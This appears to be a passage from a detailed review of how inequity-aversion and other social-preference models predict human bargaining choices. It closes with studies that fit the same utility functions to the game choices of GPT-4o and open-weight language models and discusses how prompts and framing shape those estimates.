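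For a responder, this is enough to calculate α. Suppose an agent is offered 20 of 100 points and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting when the principal adds 10 points for accepting. Accepting must then be worth −10 without the payment, so 20 − 60α = −10 and α = 0.5. But the calculation assumes, as Zhang and colleagues do, that a payment simply adds to utility. An inequity-averse agent might also count the payment when it compares its earnings with the proposer's. Each added point would then also reduce envy, and an agent with α = 0.5 would need only 6.7 points. A principal who ignored this would estimate α at 0.44.

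The no-regret assumption also limits which agents the method suits. A language model that plays each game in a fresh conversation does not learn from earlier payments, and one that sees its past rounds as text is not guaranteed to have low regret. A researcher can still offer such a model different payments and record how often it accepts, but then needs a choice rule to interpret the answers.

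## How well fitted models predict human choices in new games

A model with enough parameters can fit almost any set of past choices, so a good fit is weak evidence that the parameters describe stable preferences. Researchers therefore test a model by fitting it to some choices and predicting others, which is called out-of-sample prediction. The difficulty depends on what differs between the two sets of choices.

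| What is new | Why a forecast might fail |
|---|---|
| Only the choices | The estimates reflect random errors in the earlier choices |
| The people | The original participants were unusual |
| The payoffs | The utility function has the wrong shape, for example because dislike of inequality does not rise in a straight line |
| The game | The new game brings in motives or beliefs that the model leaves out |

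Most studies change several of these at once. For example, the Dutch study that forecast dictators' gifts from ultimatum offers changed both the people and the game. Changing more than one thing makes a successful forecast more impressive, but it also makes it harder to explain why a forecast failed.

### From one round of bargaining to several

De Bruyn and Bolton (2008), in *Estimating the Influence of Fairness on Bargaining Behavior*, asked whether people's concern for fairness is stable enough to forecast how they will bargain. They estimated this concern from one-round games, where the responder's answer ends the game. They then used the estimates to forecast play in games with several rounds, which varied in length, pie size, how fast the pie shrank and how experienced the players were.

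*A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* (Ert, Erev and Roth, 2011) describes a version of a model that combines a preference for fair treatment with quantal response. In the model, players care about their money and about their share of the total, as in the theory of Bolton and Ockenfels. Proposers and responders have different noise parameters because a responder's decision is simpler, and the noise changes as players gain experience.

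A simple example without noise shows how such a forecast works. Suppose a player who gets a share σ of a pie c has the utility

c[σ − b(½ − σ)²]

if σ is below one half, and simply values the money otherwise. If responders in one-round games refuse anything under a fifth of the pie, b is about 2.2. We can now forecast a two-round game in which 100 points shrink to 50 after a rejection. In the second round, the second player has to offer 10 of the 50 points and keeps 40. In the first round, this player therefore accepts only offers with a utility of at least 40, which means about 42 points. If the pie instead shrinks to 10 points, the same calculation gives a first offer of about 24. Players who care only about money would offer 50 and 10. The same b thus lowers the offer in one game and raises it in the other, and a forecaster can check both changes without estimating anything new.

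The test data came from six earlier studies with 20 versions of the game. De Bruyn and Bolton report that the forecasts accounted for 95% of the variation in average first offers and more than half of the variation in rejections. The abstract of a conference version, *Predicting Bargaining Behavior when Money is not All that Matters* (De Bruyn and Bolton, 2005), gives the same figures. The journal abstract gives no percentages but states that the model had substantial predictive power except when the pie was very small.

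This is strong evidence that estimates can carry over to longer games, but the 95% needs some care. The share of variation that a forecast accounts for is usually

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − average)²,

where the sums run over the versions of the game. R² compares the forecast with someone who predicts the same offer in every version. That is easy to beat when the versions differ as much as these did, since even a model without any concern for fairness predicts that offers rise with the amount left after a rejection. Some researchers report a squared correlation instead, which would still be perfect if every forecast were 10 points too high.

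Averages are also much easier to predict than individual choices. Suppose average offers have a standard deviation of 10 points across versions, and individual offers have a standard deviation of 10 points within each version. A model that predicts the true average of every version accounts for only half of the variation in individual offers. Averaging over 40 proposers per version cancels out most of their individual differences, so the same model accounts for about 98% of the variation in observed averages.

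Small samples may also help explain why rejections were harder to forecast. Proposers rarely make low offers, so few responders face them. If five responders face a low offer and each rejects it with probability one half, the observed rejection rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and no model can predict this sampling variation.

### A competition with 120 random games

Researchers who test their own model can choose games that suit it. Ert, Erev and Roth reduced this risk by generating games at random and inviting others to predict behaviour in games that nobody had played yet. In each game, the first mover chooses either Out, which ends the game with fixed payoffs, or In, which lets the second mover choose between two other pairs of payoffs. Depending on the payoffs, the game can resemble an ultimatum, trust or dictator game. Payoffs ranged from a loss of $8 to a gain of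 $8.

In the first experiment, 116 students at Harvard each played 60 of 120 games, with a new partner every time. They used the strategy method and got no feedback until the end, when one randomly chosen game determined their payment. Competitors could fit models to these results, then submitted programs to predict choices in a second experiment with 120 new games and new participants. There were separate contests for first and second movers. In each, the program with the lowest mean squared error between predicted and observed proportions across games won.

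The organisers published five baseline models for competitors to beat. One was the equilibrium for players who care only about money. Three used social utility functions: the Fehr-Schmidt model, the version of Bolton and Ockenfels's model described above, and the Charness-Rabin model with its penalty for misbehaviour. The fifth had no utility function and assumed that people follow one of seven simple rules, with probabilities that stay the same in every game. The rules include maximising one's own money, maximising the total, helping whoever has less and minimising the gap between payoffs.

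To check for overfitting, Ert and colleagues estimated the models on 60 games and tested them on the other 60, which different students had played. The errors in the table come from this test. The other columns show how much of the avoidable error each model removed, as explained below.

| Model | Error for first movers | Avoidable error removed | Error for second movers | Avoidable error removed |
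|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules | 0.0142 | 78% | 0.0027 | 86% |
| Charness-Rabin | 0.0236 | 59% | 0.0038 | 66% |
| Fehr-Schmidt | 0.0267 | 53% | 0.0070 | 6% |
| Bolton-Ockenfels | 0.0333 | 39% | 0.0068 | 9% |
| Self-interest | 0.0524 | 0% | 0.0073 | 0% |

The Fehr-Schmidt model came third for first movers and fourth for second movers. When Ert and colleagues fitted the models to all 120 games, it came third for both, but its envy and guilt parameters all fell between 0 and 0.05. In the original calibration, they average 0.85 for envy and 0.315 for guilt. The model's advantage for first movers must therefore come mostly from its noisy choice rule and from first movers' allowance for other people's errors. Second movers don't have to predict anyone's reaction, and for them inequity aversion barely improved on self-interest.

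The seven rules predicted choices much better, but mostly because of rules that have little to do with fairness. First movers follow the self-interested rule with an estimated probability of 44% and minimise the gap between payoffs with a probability of only 3%. Second movers maximise their own money with a probability of 51%, and with a probability of 35% they do the same but break ties in the other player's favour. The model's success may partly reflect differences between people, although Ert and colleagues also tried versions of the Bolton-Ockenfels and Charness-Rabin models that allowed for individual differences, and these predicted no better.

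Random games are a fair test of a general theory of behaviour but a weak test of bargaining models. Fewer than 1% of the possible games resemble an ultimatum game, and about 4% resemble a trust game. In many of the other games, one option is best for both players, so every sensible model makes the same prediction. Describing rejections of low offers perfectly would therefore reduce a model's average error very little.

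The game that self-interest predicted worst shows that preferences are still hard to separate from beliefs. The first mover could take $7 for each player or choose In, which let the second mover pick between two outcomes. In the first, the first mover gained $8 and the second mover lost $1. In the other, the first mover lost $1 and the second mover lost $7. All second movers picked the first outcome, so choosing In would have earned the first mover $8, but only 14% of first movers did so. Guilt can explain this if β is above 0.11, but caution can explain it equally well if first movers thought there was more than an 11% chance that the second mover would pick the other outcome.

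### How good is a prediction?

An error of 0.0070 means little by itself. To judge it, we need to know how badly a simple forecast would have done and how well the best possible forecast could have done. The share of the avoidable error that a model removes is

(E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*),

where E is the model's error, E₀ is the error of a simple baseline and E* is the lowest error that any forecast could expect. Economists call this ratio completeness.

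In the competition data, E* is above zero because each proportion comes from a small number of people. If a fraction p of all people would choose In, the proportion among n participants has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. With 28 choices per game in the test half, this error averages about 0.0036 for first movers and 0.0020 for second movers. The percentages in the table use these values, with self-interest as the baseline.

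The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If the baseline is instead a forecast of 50% in every game, which has an error of about 0.197, the Fehr-Schmidt model and self-interest each remove 97% of the avoidable error in predicting second movers' choices. A high score against this baseline therefore shows only that people usually prefer more money to less. To show that a social preference improves predictions, researchers should compare the model with self-interest, preferably using the same noisy choice rule for both.

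Ert and colleagues also report each model's equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people a researcher would have to watch play a game to predict choices in it as accurately as the model does. If individual choices have a variance of S² and a model's error is M after subtracting sampling error, watching m people is equally accurate when S²/m = M, so m = S²/M. For second movers, the value was 10.7 for the Fehr-Schmidt model, 28.6 for Charness and Rabin's and 66.8 for the seven rules. For first movers, it was 4.4 for the Fehr-Schmidt model, so a researcher who watched five first movers play the game would predict the others better than the model does.

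Most data sets have too few choices in the same situation to calculate E* directly, but a flexible machine-learning model can provide an estimate. The analyst trains it to predict choices from the same information the economic model uses, such as all the payoffs. If it predicts new data much better than the economic model does, the payoffs contain information that the utility function misses. If it does no better, the utility function may have captured most of the predictive information in the payoffs, but only if there was enough data to train the flexible model. With 60 games, a flexible model could easily fit noise in the sample and predict worse than a simple one.

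The comparison should also match the intended use. A machine-learning model trained on ultimatum games may predict choices in other ultimatum games well but be unable to predict choices in a trust game. A utility function can make that prediction because it assigns a value to every outcome. Comparing the two on familiar games shows how much the utility function misses there, but only a test on a new game shows whether the utility function's parameters carry over.

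### The same people in another game

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same participants play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They calculated each person's α in the Fehr-Schmidt model from the offers they would accept as a responder, and β from their choices between equal and unequal payoffs. They compared these values with the person's other choices. The model predicted behaviour reasonably well for the group as a whole, but less well for individuals.

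An invented example shows how a model can predict a group's behavior well but individuals' choices poorly. Suppose 40 of 100 people have a β high enough that the model expects them to cooperate, and 40 people do cooperate. The model has predicted the group's cooperation rate exactly. But if β has no connection with cooperation, we would expect only 16 of the 40 cooperators to have a high β. Another 36 people would defect as predicted, so the model would predict 52 people's choices correctly. Predicting that everyone defects would be correct for 60.

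People may still have stable preferences despite the weaker individual results. Each person's α came from one set of answers in one game, and any mistake in those answers weakens the link between α and the person's other choices. Part of α may also reflect anger at low offers, which plays no role when a person decides whether to contribute to a common fund. And the Fehr-Schmidt restrictions do not hold for everybody. Breitmoser and Tan note that Blanco and colleagues found some people whose choices in certain dictator games implied a β above 1.

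In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) collected over a hundred choices per person and repeated the experiment about three months later. Their model includes both reciprocity and concern for outcomes. The three types of people described earlier, including the envious minority, were stable over time. They then used the estimates to predict the same people's behaviour in other games, including trust games. Parameters estimated separately for each person predicted this behaviour only slightly better than the three types did.

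Experimenters need far fewer answers to identify a person's type than to estimate several parameters, and the type captures most of the predictive information in these choices. This suggests that much of the apparent variation within a type is noise, or at least does not carry over to other games.

### The dispute over the Fehr-Schmidt calibration

Fehr and Schmidt argued in 1999 that one distribution of α and β, chosen to match ultimatum experiments, was consistent with behaviour in several other games. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, objected that this was not a proper test. They argued that the ultimatum data did not determine the distribution, which gave Fehr and Schmidt too much freedom in choosing it, and that Fehr and Schmidt had presented the favourable evidence selectively. They also pointed out that the model makes the same prediction as self-interest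 in competitive markets, so its success there does not favour inequity aversion over self-interest.

Ultimatum offers identify only a range for a proposer's β. A proposer who knows the calibrated distribution of α offers a third of the pie if β is below about 0.24, four ninths if β is between 0.24 and 0.5, and half if β is higher. Fehr and Schmidt used 0, 0.25 and 0.6, but other values in the same ranges would produce the same offers. Those values can lead to different choices in other games. Suppose someone who is ahead can give up $1 to give the other player 50 cents. This narrows the gap by $1.50, so the person does it if β is above 0.67. Someone with β = 0.9 would therefore give up the dollar and someone with β = 0.6 would not, although both would offer half in an ultimatum game.

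In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (2010), Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge of selective reporting and defended the theory's record. The dispute also concerned their later work on contracts, which assumed a simpler population of 60% selfish and 40% fair-minded people. Binmore and Shaked saw this as a change in the parameters, whereas Fehr and Schmidt saw it as a simplification. The original calibration also has 40% of people who would share equally (those with β above 0.5), but 70% have a positive α, which represents envy, compared with 40% in the simpler version.

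The competition data support Binmore and Shaked's criticism of the calibrated parameter values. Ert and colleagues first tried the original calibration, which predicted first movers' choices only slightly better than self-interest did, and second movers' choices worse. The error was large in one game, where the first mover can leave both players with nothing or let the second mover choose between two outcomes. Either the first mover gains $5 and the second loses $4, or both lose $5. The model predicts that a second mover with α above 0.11 will choose the equal loss. In the original calibration, 70% of people have an α that high, but only 7% of second movers chose the equal loss.

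Fehr and Schmidt's broader claim, that some people will pay to avoid inequality, could still be true despite this result, because rejection rates depend heavily on the setting. When Falk and colleagues let a proposer choose between an equal split and an 8–2 split, 45% of responders rejected the unequal offer. In a similar game by Charness and Rabin, only 9% did. Ert and colleagues suggest that the other games in each experiment explain the difference. Falk and colleagues' participants saw four similar games, all of which favoured the proposer, while Charness and Rabin's saw a wide variety. People may care about inequality over the whole experiment rather than in each game, or a series of ultimatum games may remind them of situations in which others treated them unfairly. Either way, an α estimated in one set of games may not apply in another, even if the payoffs are the same.

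Games with more than two players are another difficult test. In Breitmoser and Tan's experiment, three players divided €24 by majority vote. A randomly chosen player proposed a division, which passed if at least one of the other two accepted it. If both refused, the game had a 0.95 probability of continuing with a new randomly chosen proposer. Players who care only about their own earnings would offer €7.60 to one person and nothing to the other, and keep €16.40. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts an even lower offer of about €6.43, because responders fear that they might be the one who gets nothing after a rejection. In a version that paid everyone €7.60 after a rejection, the same parameters predict an offer of €11.20.

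Proposers in fact made fairly equal offers in both versions. Breitmoser and Tan classify most participants as reference-dependent altruists, who care more about others once their own payoff reaches a reference point, and only about 10% as inequity averse. They then used this model to predict choices in Charness and Rabin's games and in three-player dictator games from two other studies. It predicted them substantially better than the Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models did. Breitmoser and Tan developed the model themselves, so a test by independent researchers would be more convincing.

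### A computer player that learned from people

We can also judge a prediction by whether it helps someone bargain. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, built a computer player that learned how people respond to offers and used what it learned to choose its own offers. They used Colored Trails, a board game in which players need tiles of particular colours to move towards a goal. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, each unused tile added 5, and each square between a player and the goal subtracted 10. Before moving, a proposer could suggest an exchange of tiles, which the responder accepted or rejected. Each point was worth one cent.

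Gal and colleagues had 32 people play 192 games with one another. Their model gave a responder's utility from an exchange as a weighted sum of four quantities: the responder's own gain, the total gain, how far ahead the responder would end up, and how much more the responder would gain than the proposer. A logit rule turned this utility into a probability of acceptance. They estimated models with one, two and three types of responder and chose the one with two, because the third type had almost no members.

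For each possible exchange, the computer calculated its expected score,

P(accept) × score if accepted + [1 − P(accept)] × score without a trade,

averaged over the two types, and proposed the exchange with the highest value. In one game, the proposer would have 75 points and the responder 150 without a trade. The computer proposed an exchange that gave both players 170, and the responder accepted. A player following the equilibrium for people who care only about money proposed 180 for itself and 155 for the responder, who refused. The extra 10 points would have been worth the risk only if the chance of acceptance was at least 90% as high as for the equal exchange.

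Gal and colleagues tested the learning computer on ten new people in 21 new games. In each game, four proposers faced the same board and tiles: the learning computer, a human and two computers following standard theories. One of the theory-based computers played the selfish equilibrium, and the other chose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of both players' gains. Participants believed all their opponents were human.

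| Proposer | Total score | Offers accepted | Offers rejected | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned social preferences | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Humans | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Selfish equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learning computer earned 37% more than the selfish equilibrium and 18% more than the human proposers, though the evidence for the second difference is weaker (p < 0.1). It had more offers rejected than humans did, but it also made offers in games where humans made none. In some of these, it asked the responder to give up points as a favour. When the computer would have had 45 points without a trade and the responder 170, it proposed 70 for itself and 150 for the responder, who accepted.

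The models can predict well without measuring the responders' motives correctly. A responder's own gain is half the sum of the total gain and the difference between the two players' gains. If the four quantities haven't been rescaled, an analyst could therefore raise the weight on the responder's own gain by 2 and lower the weights on the total and the difference by 1 each without changing any prediction. Gal and colleagues describe the responder in their one-type model as highly competitive and those in the two-type model as partly altruistic. These descriptions are less reliable than the forecasts of what responders would accept.

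The computer had to predict only responders. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, modelled proposers, using 536 decisions by 69 people in a similar game. Their model has separate weights for what a proposer wants and for what the proposer thinks the responder wants. They prove that unlimited data would determine both sets of weights if the model's assumed formulas are correct. When an offer is so attractive that the responder will almost certainly accept, the proposer's expected utility depends only on the proposer's own preferences, while less attractive offers also reveal beliefs about the responder. The model leaves out risk aversion, which Ficici and Pfeffer recognise as another possible reason for generous offers.

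They compared several models on decisions not used for fitting. The table converts each model's score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the offer a person made.

| Model of the proposer | Probability given to the actual offer |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.67% |
| Thinks responders share the proposer's preferences | 1.11% |
| Ignores the responder | 1.20% |
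| Has accurate beliefs about responders | 1.68% |
| Has beliefs estimated from the proposers' offers | 1.71% |

A proposer could have between about 40 and 400 possible offers, so individual offers are hard to predict exactly. Even the best model gave the actual offer a probability below 2%, which is two and a half times what chance would give.

Assuming accurate beliefs barely reduced predictive accuracy here, whereas it ruined the forecast of the Dutch dictators' choices. Participants in this experiment played 15 rounds and learned after each one whether the responder had accepted, so they could correct their expectations, which the Dutch proposers could not do. The model that wrongly assumes proposers expect responders to be like themselves predicted less well than the one that ignores responders. *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008)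 found in another experiment that computer players with better models of people also bargained more successfully.

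## Social preference estimates for language models

Researchers have also fitted these utility functions to the choices of language models. The calculations are the same as for people, but the parameters are harder to interpret.

### Estimates for GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues gave the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the 18 prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with students in Tilburg. In each of 50 sessions, GPT-4o stated what it would do in both roles of every game and estimated what percentage of other participants would make each choice. Lu and colleagues then fitted the same utility function, with envy, guilt and a Kantian weight, using the same logit rule. The table also shows a second set of GPT-4o estimates, from Chen, Hansen and Lu's *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*.

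| Whose choices | Envy α | Guilt β | Kantian weight κ | Noise λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Tilburg | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o (Lu and colleagues) | 0.035 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.67 | not distinguishable from zero | not reported |

The high guilt estimate reflects very cooperative play. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 30% for people, and returned cooperation in 98%, compared with 31% for people. It also responded much less to payoffs than people did. When the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 45 to 75 points and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator stayed at 90, the share of people who returned cooperation rose from 15% to 40%, while GPT-4o's share rose from 90% to 100%.

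The low λ means that GPT-4o's choices fit its estimated utility function with little noise. When one of two options is worth 5 points more, a person with λ = 7.19 picks it 67% of the time, while a player with λ = 1.77 picks it 94% of the time. A player who gives the same answer in every game can also have a low λ, provided that some set of parameters favours that answer throughout, so the estimate doesn't show that GPT-4o maximises carefully.

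The envy estimates are also hard to compare. GPT-4o has a lower α than people, yet it refused a split of 85 and 15 points in 46% of sessions, while only 19% of people did. Without the Kantian term, a responder refuses this split if α is above 0.07. The human estimate can be higher because the Kantian term makes accepting more attractive to anyone who would propose the unequal split themselves. GPT-4o nearly always proposed the equal split, so the term hardly affects its answer.

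The two sets of estimates for GPT-4o agree on high guilt but not on envy. Chen and colleagues also describe 50 sessions of 18 games, and they credit the estimates to a 2025 version of the paper by Lu and colleagues. They don't specify the version of GPT-4o, report standard errors, or explain the difference. In an ordinary ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, a responder with α = 0.035 would reject offers below 3% of the pie, and one with α = 0.18 would reject offers below 13%.

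The choices reported by Lu and colleagues (2026) fit the lower figure better. A responder with α = 0.18 would reject an 80/20 split, because accepting is worth 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2 and rejecting gives 10 points. GPT-4o accepted this split in 96% of sessions.

### How much of the generosity is guilt?

An equal split can come from guilt or from fear of rejection, as with the two proposers who both offered 50 for different reasons. GPT-4o's stated beliefs let us check which explanation its offers need. In each ultimatum game, the proposer chose between 50 points each and an unequal split, and a rejection left both players with 10. If the proposer's share of the unequal split is T and the chance of acceptance is q, proposing it brings

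qT + (1 − q) × 10

on average. For the split of 60 and 40, GPT-4o's average estimate of q was 0.72. The unequal split was therefore worth 0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 points, less than the 50 from an equal split.

| Unequal split | GPT-4o's estimate of q | Expected money from the unequal split | β needed to prefer 50 each | β needed if q is the human acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 0.72 | 46.0 | none | 0.42 |
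| 65, 35 | 0.71 | 49.1 | none | 0.44 |
| 70, 30 | 0.69 | 51.4 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 75, 25 | 0.66 | 52.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 80, 20 | 0.61 | 52.7 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 85, 15 | 0.36 | 37.0 | none | 0.37 |

In three of the six games, the equal split maximises expected money given these beliefs, so choosing it is not evidence of guilt. In the other three, a β of 0.09 is enough to explain the equal split. These figures use averages over sessions, and the 65–35 game is close, since the unequal split would be the better choice if q were 0.73. Explaining the same offers using the rates at which people actually accepted, instead of the stated beliefs, would require a β of up to 0.46.

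By the same calculation, given GPT-4o's average beliefs, investing maximises expected money in all six trust games, and cooperating does so in three of the six prisoner's dilemmas. Across all 18 games, a first mover who held these beliefs and cared only about money would make the cooperative choice in 12.

The high guilt estimate must come mainly from second movers, whose payoffs don't depend on beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays only 45, guilt alone makes a second mover return cooperation only if β is above 0.56, as in the earlier example. GPT-4o returned cooperation in 90% of these games, which fits the β estimate of 0.61.

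Another result casts doubt on whether these choices show concern for the first mover. Lu and colleagues reran the games after instructing GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible for itself. A second mover following that instruction would always defect, gaining between 5 and 45 points. GPT-4o still returned cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. It even cooperated after a defection in 34% of cases, which guilt can't explain because doing so lowers the second mover's score and leaves them further behind.

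Even the normal instructions asked participants to make the decisions they thought would maximise their points. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to work out which choice earned more, or treated cooperation as the expected answer. A researcher could check by asking the model how many points each choice earns before asking it to choose.

### Why the estimates are pseudo-true values

Lu and colleagues call their estimates pseudo-true values, meaning the parameter values that best fit the data under a model that may be wrong. They use this term because GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer in many games and because the games offered limited strategic variation. They present the parameters as a compact summary of GPT-4o's behaviour and don't claim to have measured its internal preferences or computations.

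These estimates need to be interpreted with caution because changing the instructions can change a model's choices. The main estimates come from a version of the Tilburg instructions that a machine rewrote to suit a language model. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection in 95% of cases with the original human instructions, compared with 2% with the rewritten ones, while most of its other choices hardly changed.

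A player who cooperates after a defection loses money and ends up behind, so the utility function can explain the choice only with a negative α. In one of the games, cooperating lowers the second mover's payoff from 30 to 10 and leaves them 80 points behind, which would require an α below −20/80 = −0.25. Yet under the same instructions, GPT-4o rejected the 85–15 split about half the time, which no player with a negative α would do. No single value of α fits both choices, so the estimate would depend on how many games of each kind the researcher included.

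The format of the prompts could also have affected GPT-4o's answers. Each prompt included sample answers to show how to write the reply. In the first sample for the prisoner's dilemma, the choices were to cooperate when moving first, return cooperation and defect after a defection, the same pattern that GPT-4o nearly always gave. Copying can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o departed from the sample under the original instructions. Changing the samples would show whether they influence the answers. The trust-game prompt printed in the paper is also inconsistent about which first move gives the second mover a choice, though this may be only a printing error.

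Lu and colleagues also have a partial check on the estimates, because they fine-tuned (further trained) two more versions of GPT-4o on choices they had generated from known utility functions. Each version learned from choices in 400 prisoner's dilemmas, one from those of a purely self-interested player and the other from those of a player with a Kantian weight of 0.5.

| Training choices | True α, β, κ of the training choices | Estimated α | Estimated β | Estimated κ |
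|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0, 0, 0 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian | 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The estimated Kantian weight was close to its target in the second version, but β should have been zero in both. This could mean that the training didn't fully work, that the estimates are unreliable, or both.

An estimate can look good and still mislead, as it does for the self-interested version. This agent rejected the 80–20 ultimatum split in 86% of sessions, giving up 10 points each time. A responder needs an α above 10/60 = 0.17 to do this, but the agent's estimated α is slightly negative, which predicts that it would accept the split.

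Lu and colleagues suggest that κ may be hard to estimate when an agent's beliefs about others are close to its own strategy, because the self-interested and Kantian terms then involve nearly the same payoffs. That explanation doesn't fit the self-interested version very well, because its stated beliefs in the prisoner's dilemmas were all close to 50%, but it always cooperated when moving first and always defected when moving second. Their other suggestion, that the training data were too few or too narrow, seems more plausible.

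### What a model's stated beliefs are evidence of

Whereas people's average beliefs in Tilburg were close to their choices, GPT-4o's stated beliefs were far from its own.

| Choice | GPT-4o's choices | GPT-4o's estimate for others | People's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 97% | 53% | 30% |
| Return cooperation | 98% | 67% | 31% |
| Cooperate after a defection | 2% | 33% | 6% |
| Invest in the trust game | 97% | 59% | 44% |
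| Return money in the trust game | 95% | 64% | 33% |
| Offer an equal split | 96% | 61% | 51% |
| Accept an unequal split | 92% | 63% | 91% |

Lu and colleagues call this a disconnect between beliefs and actions. The gap may be rational, because the questions asked about "other subjects", which in experiments usually means people, and someone can cooperate while expecting others not to. But the estimates differed from the human rates in the table by 24 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 21 points that would result from answering 50% every time. If the other subjects were other copies of GPT-4o, the average error would be 34 points.

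Each of the estimates lies between 50% and GPT-4o's own choice. This could reflect a weak false consensus effect, caution, or the influence of the sample answers, the first of which gave 50% for every belief. GPT-4o also wrote its choices before its beliefs in each reply. Because a language model generates text based on what it has already written, the choices could have affected the beliefs. A similar concern about people is that they invent beliefs to justify their choices.

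A belief matters for estimating preferences only if it affects the choice, and there is little sign of that in the ultimatum games. GPT-4o's estimate of the chance of acceptance fell from 72% for the 60–40 split to 36% for the 85–15 split, where proposing the unequal split would lose 13 points on average. Yet it proposed the unequal split in 8% of sessions when that split was 85–15 and in none when it was 60–40. The difference is only four sessions, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the belief affected the choice.

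GPT-4o's beliefs about others' acceptance rates do contain some information. Its estimate for others dropped sharply at the 85–15 split, as did its own acceptance rate, but GPT-4o doesn't use this information when making offers.

Researchers can test directly whether a model's offers depend on its beliefs about acceptance by stating the chance of acceptance in the prompt, varying it between fresh conversations and recording the offers. This is hard to do with people. If a model proposes 80–20 when the stated chance is 90% but an equal split when it is 40%, its offers respond to beliefs, and the chance at which it switches helps to measure β. If it offers an equal split at every stated chance below one, either β is close to 0.5 or higher, or the model's offers do not depend on the stated chance. A dictator game would not separate these two cases, because a model that always splits equally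 would do so there too, but adding an instruction to maximise the proposer's earnings might.

Without such a test, entering a model's stated beliefs into its expected utility assumes that the model acts on them. The earlier calculation, in which the equal split maximises GPT-4o's expected money in three games, therefore shows that guilt isn't needed to explain its offers in those games, but not that GPT-4o made them to avoid rejection.

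### Dictator choices and framing

In a December 2025 paper, Cook and colleagues used dictator games to avoid the problem of beliefs about acceptance. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, released in 2024 and 2025: Mistral 7B v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2 and, in a few exercises, two versions of Meta's Llama 4. Most of the models divided the money almost equally. Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt model to these choices and found a stronger aversion to inequality than people usually show in experiments.

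These estimates are high partly because the model is linear. Under a linear model, a dictator who gives half has a β of at least 0.5, which is above the human average of 0.33 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Equal splits set no upper limit on β, so how far the estimate exceeds 0.5 depends on the choice rule and on the language model's few unequal divisions. Dictator choices reveal envy only when the language model has to consider giving away more than half.

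The models' apparent fairness was fragile. They kept more for themselves when Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as an exchange of currency. Switching from the first to the third person also changed the divisions, as did control vectors, which alter a model's internal calculations in a direction associated with a particular concept. Asking a model to adopt a persona, such as someone of a given age or background, had less effect.

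People or models unsurprisingly keep more in an exchange than when dividing a gift, because different norms apply. Someone who always splits a windfall with a friend may still look for the best rate at a bank. But the Fehr-Schmidt function's only inputs are payoffs. If the available payoffs stay the same and the division changes, either α and β have changed or the function omits something that matters.

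Cook and colleagues discuss two reasons why models might favour equal splits without valuing the other player's payoff. First, companies train them on human ratings, which reward answers that seem fair and helpful. Second, models may give more socially desirable answers when the context implies that someone will judge them. Cook and colleagues cite research by Salecha and others in which GPT-4 described its personality as more outgoing and emotionally stable in such contexts.

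Models' training data also includes descriptions of these experiments. Cook and colleagues found references to game theory and behavioural economics in the reasoning that some models write before answering. The choices of such a model may reflect what it has learned about the game rather than its preferences. Cook and colleagues didn't try to separate the two, but using unfamiliar games or describing familiar ones in new ways can reduce the influence of this knowledge.

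### Ultimatum play against people and AIs

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models for ultimatum offers, and separately for the lowest share a responder should accept. They varied the size of the pie from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. The last column gives the α of a Fehr-Schmidt responder whose threshold equals the average.

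| Model | Released | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share | α at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | December 2023 | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |

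The α values only illustrate the scale, because the averages behind them combine very different answers. Llama 3.2 asked for at least half the pie in most settings but accepted almost anything when both players were AIs. No α fits a demand for half or more, so the estimate of 1.3 describes neither kind of answer.

The average offers also hide large differences by player type. Llama 3.3 offers 44% on average, close to the human average of about 40%. But in a regression that accounts for both players' types, it offers almost all of a $10 pie when it plays for itself against another AI, and about 80% when the other player is a person. When it advises a person, it recommends offering about 10% to an AI and 25% to another person.

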